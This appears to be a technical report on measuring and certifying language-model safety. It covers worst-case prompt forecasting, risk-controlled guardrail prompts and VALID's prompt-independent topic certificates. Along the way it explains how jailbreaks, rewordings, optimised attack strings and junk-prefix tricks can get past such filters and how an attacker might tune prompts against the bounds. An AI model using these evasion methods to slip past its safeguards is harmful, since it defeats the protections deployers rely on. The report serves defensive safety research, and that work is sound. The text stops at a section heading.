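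Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast the worst prompt that a model will meet in a large deployment. They measure the elicitation probability q of each prompt in a small test set and convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

The score rises with q. Next, they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending this line to the point where the share is 1/n gives a forecast for the worst of n prompts. The line is expected to be straight because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the highest values follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail, in which the relationship is close to linear.

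Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. A test that samples one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly be clean, but 100,000 prompts in deployment would include one that produces an off-topic reply one time in ten.

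To test the method, the researchers generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling replies but ignores harmful replies worded differently.

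The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment that sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

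A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test set, and a small set may not reach the part of the distribution where the relationship is linear. The forecast also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt to the model, which their experiments don't cover. Their longest forecasts extended about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would require six.

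Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling is expensive, and Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered model, and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

Suppose that half of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and that the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those harmful answers than the model that was sampled. Each one then counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to find one that was harmful. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

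The estimates also depend heavily on exact wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was just under one in a million. Another model reworded the request 25 times without trying to attack Phi-4, and the most effective rewording raised the probability to 19%. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely to another. The smallest estimates are hard to verify because the researchers compared their method with only 10,000 ordinary samples per request.

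Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes prediction easier. The method also needs access to the model's weights (its internal parameters) and relies on a judge that can make mistakes.

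Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare events without access to the model's weights. Their method, RARETRAP, sends the model random prompts, keeps the ones with the most severe results and makes small changes to them. It keeps a changed prompt only if the result is still severe enough, then raises the severity threshold and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, the estimated probability that a random prompt would meet the sixth threshold is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

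Eshra and colleagues tested the method on responses that were far too long or repetitive in ten open models, and on length alone in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It can produce an estimate from as few as 200 replies. But its prompts are token sequences built from random numbers, and the estimates varied substantially depending on how those sequences were generated. Eshra and colleagues therefore use the results to compare models, not to estimate how often real users will see the behaviour. To apply the method to topic restriction, a tester would also need a score for how close each response came to being forbidden, because a yes-or-no label can't guide the early stages.

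### Statistical risk control

Statistical risk control has a more modest aim. The deployer decides what failure rate it can tolerate, then uses data to choose a setting that very probably stays below it. For a topic filter, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Choose a tolerated risk α, such as letting through 5% of off-topic requests. Also choose an error chance δ, the largest acceptable probability that the procedure approves a setting whose true risk is above α.
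2. List the candidate settings, such as several thresholds for the filter.
3. Run each setting on calibration data, which are labelled requests that nobody used to build the filter or choose the candidates.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true risk of each setting.
5. Accept only the settings whose upper bound is no higher than α. Of these, use the one with the fewest false refusals. If no setting qualifies, approve none.

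Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, gives a simple upper bound:

upper bound = observed risk + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose that a filter lets through 10 of 1,000 off-topic calibration requests, so the observed risk is 1%, and that δ is 0.05. Then:

√(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039

upper bound ≈ 1% + 3.9% = 4.9%

A deployer with α = 5% can accept this setting. But if the deployer tries 20 settings, one may do well on the calibration data by luck. The common Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings. This raises the upper bound to 6.5%, so the deployer has to reject the same setting.

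Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it holds for any risk score between 0 and 1. When each result is a pass or a failure, the Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial probabilities and gives about 1.7% for the single-setting example. With no failures in 1,000 trials, it gives 0.3%, the same as the 3/n bound, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.9%. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that the Clopper–Pearson bound is never higher than Hoeffding's.

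These procedures grew out of conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to give a model's predictions statistical guarantees. A 2021 method by Bates and colleagues extended it to risk control, but the method requires that the risk only rise or only fall as the threshold increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues removed that condition the same year with "learn then test", which tests each setting separately, so it works for any list of settings.

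The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the calibration data. It assumes that calibration prompts and future prompts are random draws from the same distribution. A single prompt can draw the model off topic every time without violating the guarantee, if that prompt is rare in the distribution.

### Choosing a guardrail prompt with a guarantee

Jawad and colleagues apply risk control to guardrails in which a general-purpose language model reads a request or response and answers "block" or "allow". Such a guardrail often has no adjustable threshold, so the candidate settings are different system prompts. The risk is the missed-attack rate, the share of malicious examples that the guardrail allows. Among the prompts that pass, they choose the one that allows the most harmless examples.

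One procedure, CPS, generates 20 prompts from training data and then applies learn-then-test, with the Clopper–Pearson bound and the Bonferroni correction. The other, CRISP, rewrites its prompts over 20 rounds based on earlier certification results. Reusing the same calibration data would normally invalidate the guarantee, because the prompts could come to fit that particular sample. CRISP avoids this by giving the search only limited, rounded information about the calibration results.

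The researchers set δ to 0.10 and used four datasets covering hidden or direct malicious instructions, leaked system prompts and disclosure of private information. The table shows results for BIPIA, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in otherwise harmless text. For BIPIA, they calibrated on 903 malicious examples and tested on 294 malicious and 303 harmless ones.

| Tolerated missed attacks (%) | Procedure | GPT-4o mini: attacks missed (%) | GPT-4o mini: harmless allowed (%) | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks missed (%) | GPT-5.4 mini: harmless allowed (%) |
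|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | CPS | 6 | 84 | No prompt certified | – |
| 10 | CRISP | 2 | 58 | 1 | 78 |
| 20 | CPS | 12 | 86 | No prompt certified | – |
| 20 | CRISP | 11 | 86 | 14 | 85 |
| 30 | CPS | 25 | 88 | 17 | 86 |
| 30 | CRISP | 20 | 86 | 18 | 89 |

Every certified prompt stayed below the tolerated risk on the test data. The starting prompt had missed 60% of attacks with GPT-4o mini and 38% with GPT-5.4 mini. But strict limits led to overblocking. At a tolerated risk of 10%, CRISP's prompt for GPT-4o mini blocked 42% of harmless examples. Even that limit allows one missed attack in ten, far more than one in a billion.

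Small datasets make certification harder. Deepset, a collection of direct attacks, had only 149 malicious calibration examples, so under CPS's formula a prompt could miss at most five (3.4%) and still qualify for a limit of 10%. CPS found no such prompt for either model. Across both datasets of malicious instructions, CPS failed to certify a prompt in four of 12 cases, while CRISP succeeded in all 12.

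One good test result could be luck, so the researchers split the BIPIA data in 50 ways and ran CRISP on each split. At a tolerated risk of 20%, it certified a prompt in 49 of the splits, and all 49 stayed below the limit on test data. At 30%, all 50 did. The guarantee requires a success rate of only 90%, so the procedure was stricter than necessary.

Jawad and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could send up to 100 variations of the same attack and needed only one to get through. Against a prompt from GEPA, an optimiser with no risk limit, 80% of attacks eventually succeeded. CRISP's strictest prompt kept the rate at or below 7%. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only 30 attacks, and two successes out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. The researchers state that their guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts or attackers who adapt. Changing the mix of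 attacks, the users or the judging model can also invalidate it.

### Risk control during generation

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines risk control with a method that corrects a response while the model is writing it. A guard classifier checks the text at the end of each claim, usually a sentence or a line. If the claim looks unsafe, the software deletes it and the model tries again. After too many failed attempts, the software randomly changes the model's internal state to get a different continuation.

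C-SafeGen defines the risk of a response y to a prompt x as:

risk = 1 − G("safe" | x, y)

Here G is the guard classifier's estimated probability that the response is safe. Because this risk is a score between 0 and 1, the method uses the lower of two bounds that are tighter than the simple Hoeffding formula. For an average risk of 1% on 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.9%. The theorem's proof relies on inequalities about averages, so it supports a limit on the average risk across prompts like the calibration data, although the theorem appears to limit the risk of a single response.

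The researchers tested C-SafeGen with two Llama models on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests. They added character strings optimised by a search program to break each model's restrictions. The calculated bounds were close to the average risk on test data, and the claim-by-claim method had the lowest risk of the six compared. In a separate experiment with a tolerated risk of 10%, every certified setting stayed below that level. The method took about seven seconds per response, or under five when it reused earlier computation. Generating ten full responses and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and had a higher average risk.

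All these risk figures depend on the guard classifier's scores. If the classifier rates a harmful response as safe, C-SafeGen releases it and also counts it as low-risk. More calibration data can't correct this if the classifier always misses the same kind of response. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends heavily on the classifier's quality, and that new kinds of user requests or attacks may make it fail. The attack strings in their tests targeted the underlying models, so the tests didn't measure how well the method works against an attacker who also adapts to the guard classifier.

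## How can a topic restriction be proved for every prompt?

Unlike a guarantee from statistical risk control, one that covers every prompt can't depend on which prompts people send. Emde and colleagues get such a guarantee by scoring each response with a guide model, a small language model that is trained only on on-topic text and never receives the prompt. An attacker's prompt can change which response the main model writes, but not the guide model's score for any particular response.

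A guard classifier that reads only the response wouldn't be enough for a proof. If it wrongly allows one piece of tax-fraud advice, it will allow that advice every time, and some prompt may make the main model write it almost every time. VALID instead compares the guide's probability for a response with the main model's probability of writing the same response. A medical guide gives a long piece of tax-fraud advice a tiny probability, so VALID can release that advice only on prompts where the main model is also very unlikely to write it.

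### From copyright to topic restriction

The method comes from work on copyright. In US law, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the protected work and produced something substantially similar, so two poets who independently write the same poem haven't copied each other. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, made this idea a mathematical condition called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work C in the training data, the model must never be much more likely to produce any given output than a safe model trained without C. The safe model could reproduce C only by coincidence, so the real model will rarely reproduce it either.

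To compare the real model p with the safe model, they use the maximum divergence:

Δ(p ‖ safe) = the largest value, over all outputs y, of log₂ [p(y | x) / safe(y | x)]

This takes the output whose probability is highest relative to the safe model and expresses the ratio in bits, where each bit is a doubling. The model p is k-near access-free if the divergence is at most k for every prompt and every protected work. This means that:

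p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y | x)

If k = 10, no output is more than 1,024 times as likely under p as under the safe model. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, because a group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs. If the safe model has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of writing something substantially similar to C, p's probability of doing so is at most about 10⁻²⁷.

Vyas and colleagues also consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio instead of taking its largest value. A bound on this divergence is easier to satisfy, but it gives a similar limit only if the logarithm is rarely far from its average.

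Training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would take far too much compute. Vyas and colleagues therefore split the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and train one model on each half. They then give each output a probability proportional to the lower of the probabilities the two models assign it. Suppose one model writes out a copyrighted poem half the time, the other writes out a different poem half the time, and they otherwise behave identically. Each poem has zero probability under one of the models, so the combined model produces only the outputs that both models share and never either poem.

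Calculating this combined distribution directly may be impractical for large models. A second algorithm, CP-k, draws an output from an ordinary model and compares its probability under that model with its probability under each safe model. It accepts the output only if the logarithm of each ratio is at most k, and otherwise draws again. VALID uses the same loop with a guide in place of the safe models. Vyas and colleagues had already suggested that a safe model could be trained on a small "golden dataset" that people had checked carefully, which is similar to how a guide is made.

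### Why the guide can't see the prompt

In the copyright method, the safe model reads the same prompt as the real one. If a user pastes in a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it, the safe model will probably do so, which means the real model can too without violating the condition. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since pasting a text into a word processor doesn't make the word processor an infringer. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) criticizes the condition, proving that models can satisfy it and still enable verbatim copying, and noting that it guarantees nothing across many prompts.

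If the guide read the prompt, a user could easily get around the topic restriction by pasting tax-fraud advice into the prompt and asking a medical chatbot to repeat it. The guide, like the chatbot, would give the repeated text a high probability, so the comparison would not detect the off-topic answer.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe a similar problem with jailbreaks in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their method compares several models and releases a response only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it. They expect it to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, whereas one jailbreak often works on many.

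Emde and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the guide only the response. Its score, G(y), therefore does not depend on the prompt x, unlike L(y | x). The guide loses any context from the prompt, but no jailbreak in the prompt can change how it scores a given response.

### Atomic and domain certificates

An atomic certificate limits the probability of one response. A model L has an atomic certificate for the response y if:

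for every prompt x, L(y | x) ≤ ε_y

The subscript in ε_y shows that each response has its own limit. The certificate covers one exact sequence of tokens, so changing one word gives a different response with a different limit.

Ordinary language models can't have useful atomic certificates, because a user can ask them to repeat a text. A prompt that begins "Repeat after me" may raise the probability of a short text to nearly 1, and ε_y can't be lower than that probability. Emde and colleagues know of no non-vacuous certificates for general-purpose models.

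A domain certificate applies one limit to each response in the forbidden set F separately:

for every prompt x and every response y in F, L(y | x) ≤ ε

The single number ε must be at least the largest atomic limit in F. If F contained only three responses, with limits of 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁰, the domain certificate would be 10⁻⁹. Since nobody can list all of F, Emde and colleagues calculate ε from a finite collection of off-topic responses.

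On-topic responses have atomic limits too, but the deployer wants these to be high enough that the system can still give useful answers.

An ideal version of the method would compare the main model L with an oracle Ω that produces on-topic text and gives every forbidden response a probability of zero. If the divergence between L and Ω were at most k for every prompt, then L(y | x) would be at most 2^k × Ω(y). This bound is zero for a forbidden response, so the model could never produce one. No such oracle exists, so the guide approximates it, giving forbidden responses small probabilities instead of zero. The smaller those probabilities are, the tighter the certificate is.

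### How VALID works

The deployer needs a main model L, a guide G, a threshold k and a maximum number of draws T. For each prompt x, the software then does the following:

1. Draw a response y from the main model. Record its probability L(y | x) and its length N in tokens.
2. Run the guide on y without the prompt to get G(y), the probability it gives the response. The guide doesn't write anything.
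3. Release y if log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN.
4. Otherwise, discard y and return to step 1.
5. After T discarded responses, abstain, which means telling the user that the system can't answer.

Together, these steps define a new system, M, and M(y | x) is the probability that a user who sends x receives y. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt x:

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The proof starts with a single round, in which the software draws y with probability L(y | x). If y fails the test in step 3, the user can't receive it, so M(y | x) is zero and the bound holds. If y passes, then log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] is at most kN, so L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). The chance of releasing y in any one round is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T rounds, so M(y | x) is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

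The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the same bound applies to every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. It would also hold if an attacker had a copy of the guide.

The proof doesn't depend on how the guide was trained, so the bound would hold even for a guide that produced random probabilities. Training determines whether the bound is useful. A good guide gives forbidden responses very low probabilities and on-topic responses probabilities high enough to pass the test.

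Emde and colleagues train their guides from scratch. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that such guides generalise poorly because they have had so little training, and propose starting from pretrained models instead. The theorem would still apply, but a pretrained model has usually learned from text on many subjects, so it might also give forbidden responses higher probabilities, which would loosen the certificates for those responses.

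The proof assumes that L(y | x) is the probability with which the software actually draws y. If the deployer changes the sampling settings to favour the most probable tokens, the test has to use the changed probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable token, each prompt has only one possible response, with probability 1. That response passes only if 2^(kN) × G(y) is at least 1, so every response the system released would have a vacuous bound. VALID therefore needs some randomness in the main model to give useful certificates.

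### Why the number of draws has a limit

Redrawing helps legitimate users because the system abstains less often. Suppose that 10% of the main model's possible answers to a medical question fail the test. With one draw, the system abstains 10% of the time. With three draws, it abstains only when all three fail, which happens 0.1% of the time, but the bound on every response triples.

Redrawing also makes each acceptable response more likely, because the software has several chances to draw it. Let φ be the probability that a single draw fails the test on a given prompt. The second round happens with probability φ, the third with probability φ², and so on. For a response that passes the test:

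M(y | x) = L(y | x) × (1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(T−1))

The sum in brackets is also the average number of draws, so it measures the extra computing. Each of its T terms is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed T. Without a limit on draws, the sum would be 1/(1 − φ), and an attacker who found a prompt on which 99.9% of draws failed could multiply the probability of any accepted response by 1,000. With T = 5, the same prompt would multiply the probability by slightly less than 5.

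CP-k has no limit on draws, so its guarantee depends on the prompt. Vyas and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most k + log₂(1/ν), where ν is the share of draws that pass. The second term adds one bit if half the draws pass and about ten bits if one in 1,000 passes. Emde and colleagues stop after T draws, which replaces this term, which an attacker could influence, with a number the deployer chooses.

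Kalai and colleagues use a similar limit. Their algorithm abstains after R rounds, and its probability of producing an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the safest models in the group. As in VALID, allowing more rounds reduces abstentions but loosens the guarantee.

### A worked example

In one of their medical experiments, Emde and colleagues found that a threshold of k = 5.35 best separated on-topic from off-topic answers. The theorem uses powers of 2, which implies base-2 logarithms, so at this threshold the main model's probability can be up to 2^5.35, or about 41, times the guide's per token.

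Take a forbidden response of N = 30 tokens and let T = 1. Let g be the guide's average probability per token, meaning the geometric mean, which gives G(y) when multiplied by itself 30 times. The bound is then:

2^(5.35 × 30) × 1 × g³⁰ = (2^5.35 × g)³⁰ ≈ (40.8 × g)³⁰

The bound is vacuous if 40.8 × g is 1 or more, which happens when g is at least 1/40.8, or about 2.45%. Below that point, the bound falls quickly because the expression is raised to the 30th power:

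| Guide's average probability per token | Bound on the 30-token response |
|---|---|
| 2.45% or more | Vacuous |
| 2% | 0.002 |
| 1.14% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.5% | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

Cutting the guide's average by about half, from 2.45% to 1.14% per token, lowers the bound from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Small improvements in the guide can therefore tighten a certificate enormously, and small errors can make it useless. Allowing more draws matters much less. With T = 5, the bound at 1.14% would rise to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and lowering the guide's average to about 1.08% would bring it back to 10⁻¹⁰.

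Short responses are harder to certify. With the same threshold and one draw, the bound for a 100-token response reaches 10⁻¹⁰ if the guide's average probability per token is about 1.95%, but a 10-token response needs an average of about 0.25%. When 2^k × g is above 1, extra tokens raise the bound, so long responses have no useful certificate.

### Why the threshold grows with length

CP-k uses the same threshold k for every output, while VALID uses kN, which grows with the length of the response. Emde and colleagues explain the change with an artificial example. The main model gives each token a probability of 0.1 in both an on-topic and an off-topic response. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the on-topic response and 0.01 in the off-topic one. The main model's probability per token is therefore 2 times the guide's in the on-topic response and 10 times in the off-topic one.

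After N tokens, the ratios are 2^N and 10^N, so their base-2 logarithms are N and about 3.32N:

| Length in tokens | On-topic log ratio | Off-topic log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 33.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 99.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 332.2 |

No fixed threshold works for all these lengths. A threshold of 10 would reject on-topic responses longer than 10 tokens but accept a three-token off-topic response, whose log ratio is just under 10. Raising the threshold to 100 would accept on-topic responses of 100 tokens, but also off-topic ones of 30. A threshold of kN, with any k between 1 and 3.32, separates the two kinds of response at every length.

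The example also shows that a low bound alone doesn't block a response. Let k = 2, N = 30 and T = 1, and suppose the main model gives both responses a probability of 10⁻³⁰. For the on-topic response, the bound is about 10⁻²¹, far above the main model's probability, so the system can release it as usual. For the off-topic response, the bound is about 10⁻⁴², and the main model's probability is roughly a trillion times higher, so the response fails the test. A certificate adds protection only if its bound is below the probability that the main model could otherwise give the response under some prompt.

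Real responses are less regular than this, because the ratio varies from token to token. Emde and colleagues suggest that a more complex function of length might separate the two kinds better. Scaling the threshold also means that the limits for a set of responses no longer add up as neatly as they do in the copyright method, because the factor 2^(kN) depends on response length.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) also lets the allowance grow with length, but applies it while the model is writing. It combines a capable model that may have memorised copyrighted text with a safe model trained only on openly licensed text. For each new token, it mixes the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the capable model as the remaining allowance permits. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the allowance, and the rest carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks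 like the opening of a memorised text, the allowance starts lower.

This avoids discarding finished responses. He and colleagues report that it removed up to 75% of the measured difference in copying between the capable model and the safe model. But their safe model reads the prompt, so using the method to restrict topics would have the weakness described above. The main version of the method also limits the average log ratio rather than the maximum, which gives a weaker guarantee for any individual response.

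### What an attacker can still do

Ordinary jailbreaks try to make a forbidden response as probable as possible. Against VALID, this can make an attack fail. With T = 1, the system's behaviour for a given response is simple:

- If L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), then M(y | x) = L(y | x).
- If L(y | x) is any higher, then M(y | x) = 0.

The 30-token response in the worked example has a guide average of 1% and a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹². If a jailbreak makes the main model write this response half the time, the response fails the test every time. A prompt that gives the response a probability of 10⁻¹³ would let it pass, but the main model would write it only once in ten trillion attempts. The attacker's best prompt brings the probability as close as possible to 2 × 10⁻¹² without going over.

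Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the response "The cow drinks milk" and three prompts. The response is very likely after a request to repeat it, moderately likely after "What does a cow drink?", and less likely still after "Which animal drinks milk?", since many other animals would fit. If it fails the test after "What does a cow drink?", it must also fail after the request to repeat it, because the guide's score is the same and the main model's probability is higher. It might pass after "Which animal drinks milk?". To get the response through, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes it less likely.

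Finding the best prompt is also harder than ordinary jailbreaking, because the attacker has to raise the main model's probability without crossing a limit that depends on the guide, and would normally see only whether the system answered or abstained. Emde and colleagues suggest that this might make VALID harder to attack than the main model alone, but the certificate doesn't rely on this added difficulty.

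The bound also limits repeated attempts. Someone who sends a million prompts has at most a million times the single-prompt probability of receiving a particular response. For the 30-token response above, that limit is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 500,000, even if the attacker adapts each prompt to the previous replies.

The proof doesn't need a sharp cut-off between passing and failing. Vyas and colleagues also describe a smoother version of CP-k, which sometimes accepts an output that is over the threshold. Adapted to VALID, it would release such a response with probability 2^(kN) × G(y) / L(y | x). The main model draws the response with probability L(y | x), so the chance of releasing it in one round is exactly 2^(kN) × G(y), and the theorem still holds. Emde and colleagues suggest that this rule might separate on-topic from off-topic responses better. An attacker would no longer need to keep the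 response improbable under the main model, but couldn't push the chance of its release above the same bound.

An attacker can also try to change the response itself. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the attacker prompts the main model to repeat a string of junk characters and then explain how to build a bomb. The guide reads the string as part of the response, and the right string might make the guide give a higher probability to the text that follows. The theorem still covers the full response, including the junk characters, but G(y) would be higher and the bound looser. Emde and colleagues consider the attack unlikely to produce coherent instructions because the guide's training data contained nothing about building bombs.

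## What did the certified method achieve, and what did it cost?

The theorem behind VALID holds even if the guide is useless, so only experiments can show whether the bounds are low enough to matter and how many good answers the filter rejects. Emde and colleagues ran three main experiments, all with small open models from 2024.

### The three test systems

For each experiment, the researchers chose a subject, trained a guide on text about it and collected other text to stand in for the forbidden set F.

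| Subject | Main model | Guide size (parameters) | On-topic text | Text standing in for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b (2 billion parameters) | 34 million | TinyShakespeare, a collection of the plays' text | Film reviews, sentences from a reasoning test and an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | Computing categories of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts | The other categories, plus all the off-topic text from the Shakespeare experiment |
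| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 184 million | PubMedQA, about 200,000 questions and answers on medical research | SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, without its medical subjects |

They included the Bible because its language resembles Shakespeare's. In the Shakespeare and news experiments, the prompt was the first 128 tokens of a passage and the response was the next 128. The medical experiment is closest to a real chatbot, with a question as the prompt and an answer as the response. Its guide was trained first on PubMedQA and then on answers Llama-3-8B had written to PubMedQA questions, so it also learned how the main model writes.

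Emde and colleagues used a toy task to check how much worse a small on-topic model would do on its own. Each model had to produce a string of characters, an instruction such as "sort", and the correct result. A small model trained only on sorting numbers got 60% to 67% of the sequences right, while a larger model trained on every version of the task got 91% to 93%.

### Bounds on the datasets' own answers

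The first tests used responses from the datasets, whose labels are reliable. The researchers set the threshold k so that VALID wrongly refused 10% of on-topic responses. At that threshold, at least 95% of off-topic responses in all three experiments had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

On-topic responses had higher bounds than off-topic ones, as they should, but the two groups overlapped more in the medical experiment. The off-topic responses there were shorter, and short texts have higher probabilities whatever their subject. When the researchers resampled the data so that both groups had the same mix of lengths, from 15 to 38 tokens, the gap between their bounds widened.

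Since any long response is improbable anyway, Emde and colleagues measure what VALID adds by calculating a constriction ratio for each response:

constriction ratio = bound for the main model alone / bound for the main model with VALID

The main model alone has only a vacuous bound, so the researchers compare VALID's bound with the probability that the main model gives the response after the ordinary prompt paired with it in the dataset. If that probability is 10⁻²⁰ and VALID's bound is 10⁻⁴⁴, the ratio is 10²⁴. An attacker could write a prompt that makes the main model far more likely to give the same response, so the ratio understates how much VALID improves on the main model's worst case.

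At a false refusal rate of 10%, the median ratio for off-topic medical answers was about 10²⁴, and 99% of the ratios were above 10⁶. The medians for Shakespeare and computer science news were higher still. Over a 30-token response, though, a ratio of 10²⁴ is a factor of only about six per token.

At a looser threshold of k = 5.35, VALID rejected 99% of off-topic medical answers and only 1% of on-topic ones, with a median ratio of 10¹⁹. In the Shakespeare and news experiments, the ratio was highest for the off-topic responses that the main model was most likely to write, which are the ones a deployer most needs to block.

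### Answers the main model wrote itself

In a real chatbot, VALID checks what the main model writes. Emde and colleagues therefore repeated the medical experiment with Llama-3-8B's own answers to the on-topic and off-topic questions. At the threshold that best separated the two groups, the median ratio was 10⁴⁰, which they take as a sign of how strict VALID is.

The ratio varies widely around its median. The next table gives the base-10 logarithm of the ratio for the off-topic answers, with the 184-million-parameter guide and one draw.

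| On-topic answers refused (%) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −198 | −10 | 43 |
| 5 | −42 | 18 | 162 |
| 10 | −8 | 33 | 229 |
| 20 | 3 | 50 | 302 |
| 50 | 15 | 89 | 477 |

A negative value means that VALID's bound is higher than the probability the main model gave the answer. With one draw, VALID releases the answer under this same condition. At least a tenth of the off-topic answers would therefore have reached the user at 10% false refusals, where the 10th percentile is −8, and at least half would have at 1% false refusals. This is consistent with the theorem, because each released wording was very improbable, but a user who asked an off-topic question would still have got an answer.

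Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested the guide that Emde and colleagues released. On answers from the dataset, the guide wrongly refused 2.7% of medical responses and let through 7.6% of off-topic ones. On answers written by the main model, it wrongly refused 9.4% and let through 9.5%. Their off-topic questions came from a wider mix of sources, including conversations with ChatGPT.

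### The cost of a chosen bound

A deployer would probably start with an acceptable bound ε and then look for a threshold that achieves it. Emde and colleagues do this by solving for k in:

largest value, over the off-topic collection, of [kN + log₂ T + log₂ G(y)] = log₂ ε

The response with the highest bound determines the threshold for every other response. Suppose that response has 10 tokens and the deployer wants to lower ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. The threshold has to fall until the allowed ratio between the two models is 100,000 times smaller over those 10 tokens, or about 3.2 times smaller per token. For an on-topic answer of 40 tokens, the allowed ratio is then 10²⁰ times smaller. One short forbidden response can therefore cause the system to refuse many long, legitimate answers.

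In the medical experiment, the method refused 15% of on-topic answers with a certificate of ε = 10⁻⁵. This certificate is much weaker than the bounds for 95% of responses, which were below 10⁻¹⁰, because it has to cover the worst response too. It is also 10,000 times looser than the 10⁻⁹ that Emde and colleagues recommend. If an attacker who had found the best possible prompt sent all 315 million requests in a year, a bound of 10⁻⁵ would allow about 3,150 releases of the worst response.

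To measure the effect on usefulness, the researchers adapted two existing tests of medical knowledge. In PubMedQA, the main model answered each question by choosing "yes", "no" or "maybe". It scored a point only if it chose correctly and VALID accepted the full written answer supplied with the dataset. The other test, MMLU-Med, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical and related subjects in MMLU, and was scored in the same way.

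| Certificate | PubMedQA score (%) | MMLU-Med score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 73.4 | – |
| ε = 1 (vacuous) | – | 37.1 |
| ε = 10⁻⁵ | 66.7 | – |
| ε = 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7 | 14.1 |

With VALID, the model lost about 9% of its correct answers on PubMedQA at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 35% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues write on their project page that the model can still answer medical questions correctly at 10⁻¹⁰, which is true for about two thirds of the questions it would otherwise have got right. These losses may be underestimates, because the test used the dataset's answers rather than the longer, less predictable ones that the main model would write.

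The MMLU-Med results are much worse. With a looser threshold, the model scored 65%, so reaching even the vacuous bound of ε = 1 lowered its score by about 28 points. Emde and colleagues, who corrected an error in the MMLU results of an earlier version of the paper, attribute the losses to differences between the two datasets. The guide was trained on PubMedQA's answers about research, whereas a correct MMLU-Med answer to a question about a thyroid disease might be "It is a cause of ophthalmoplegia". They believe that training the guide on such answers would help a great deal, but they didn't try it. A deployer would therefore need training text that matches its users' questions in format as well as subject.

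### Which responses the researchers left out

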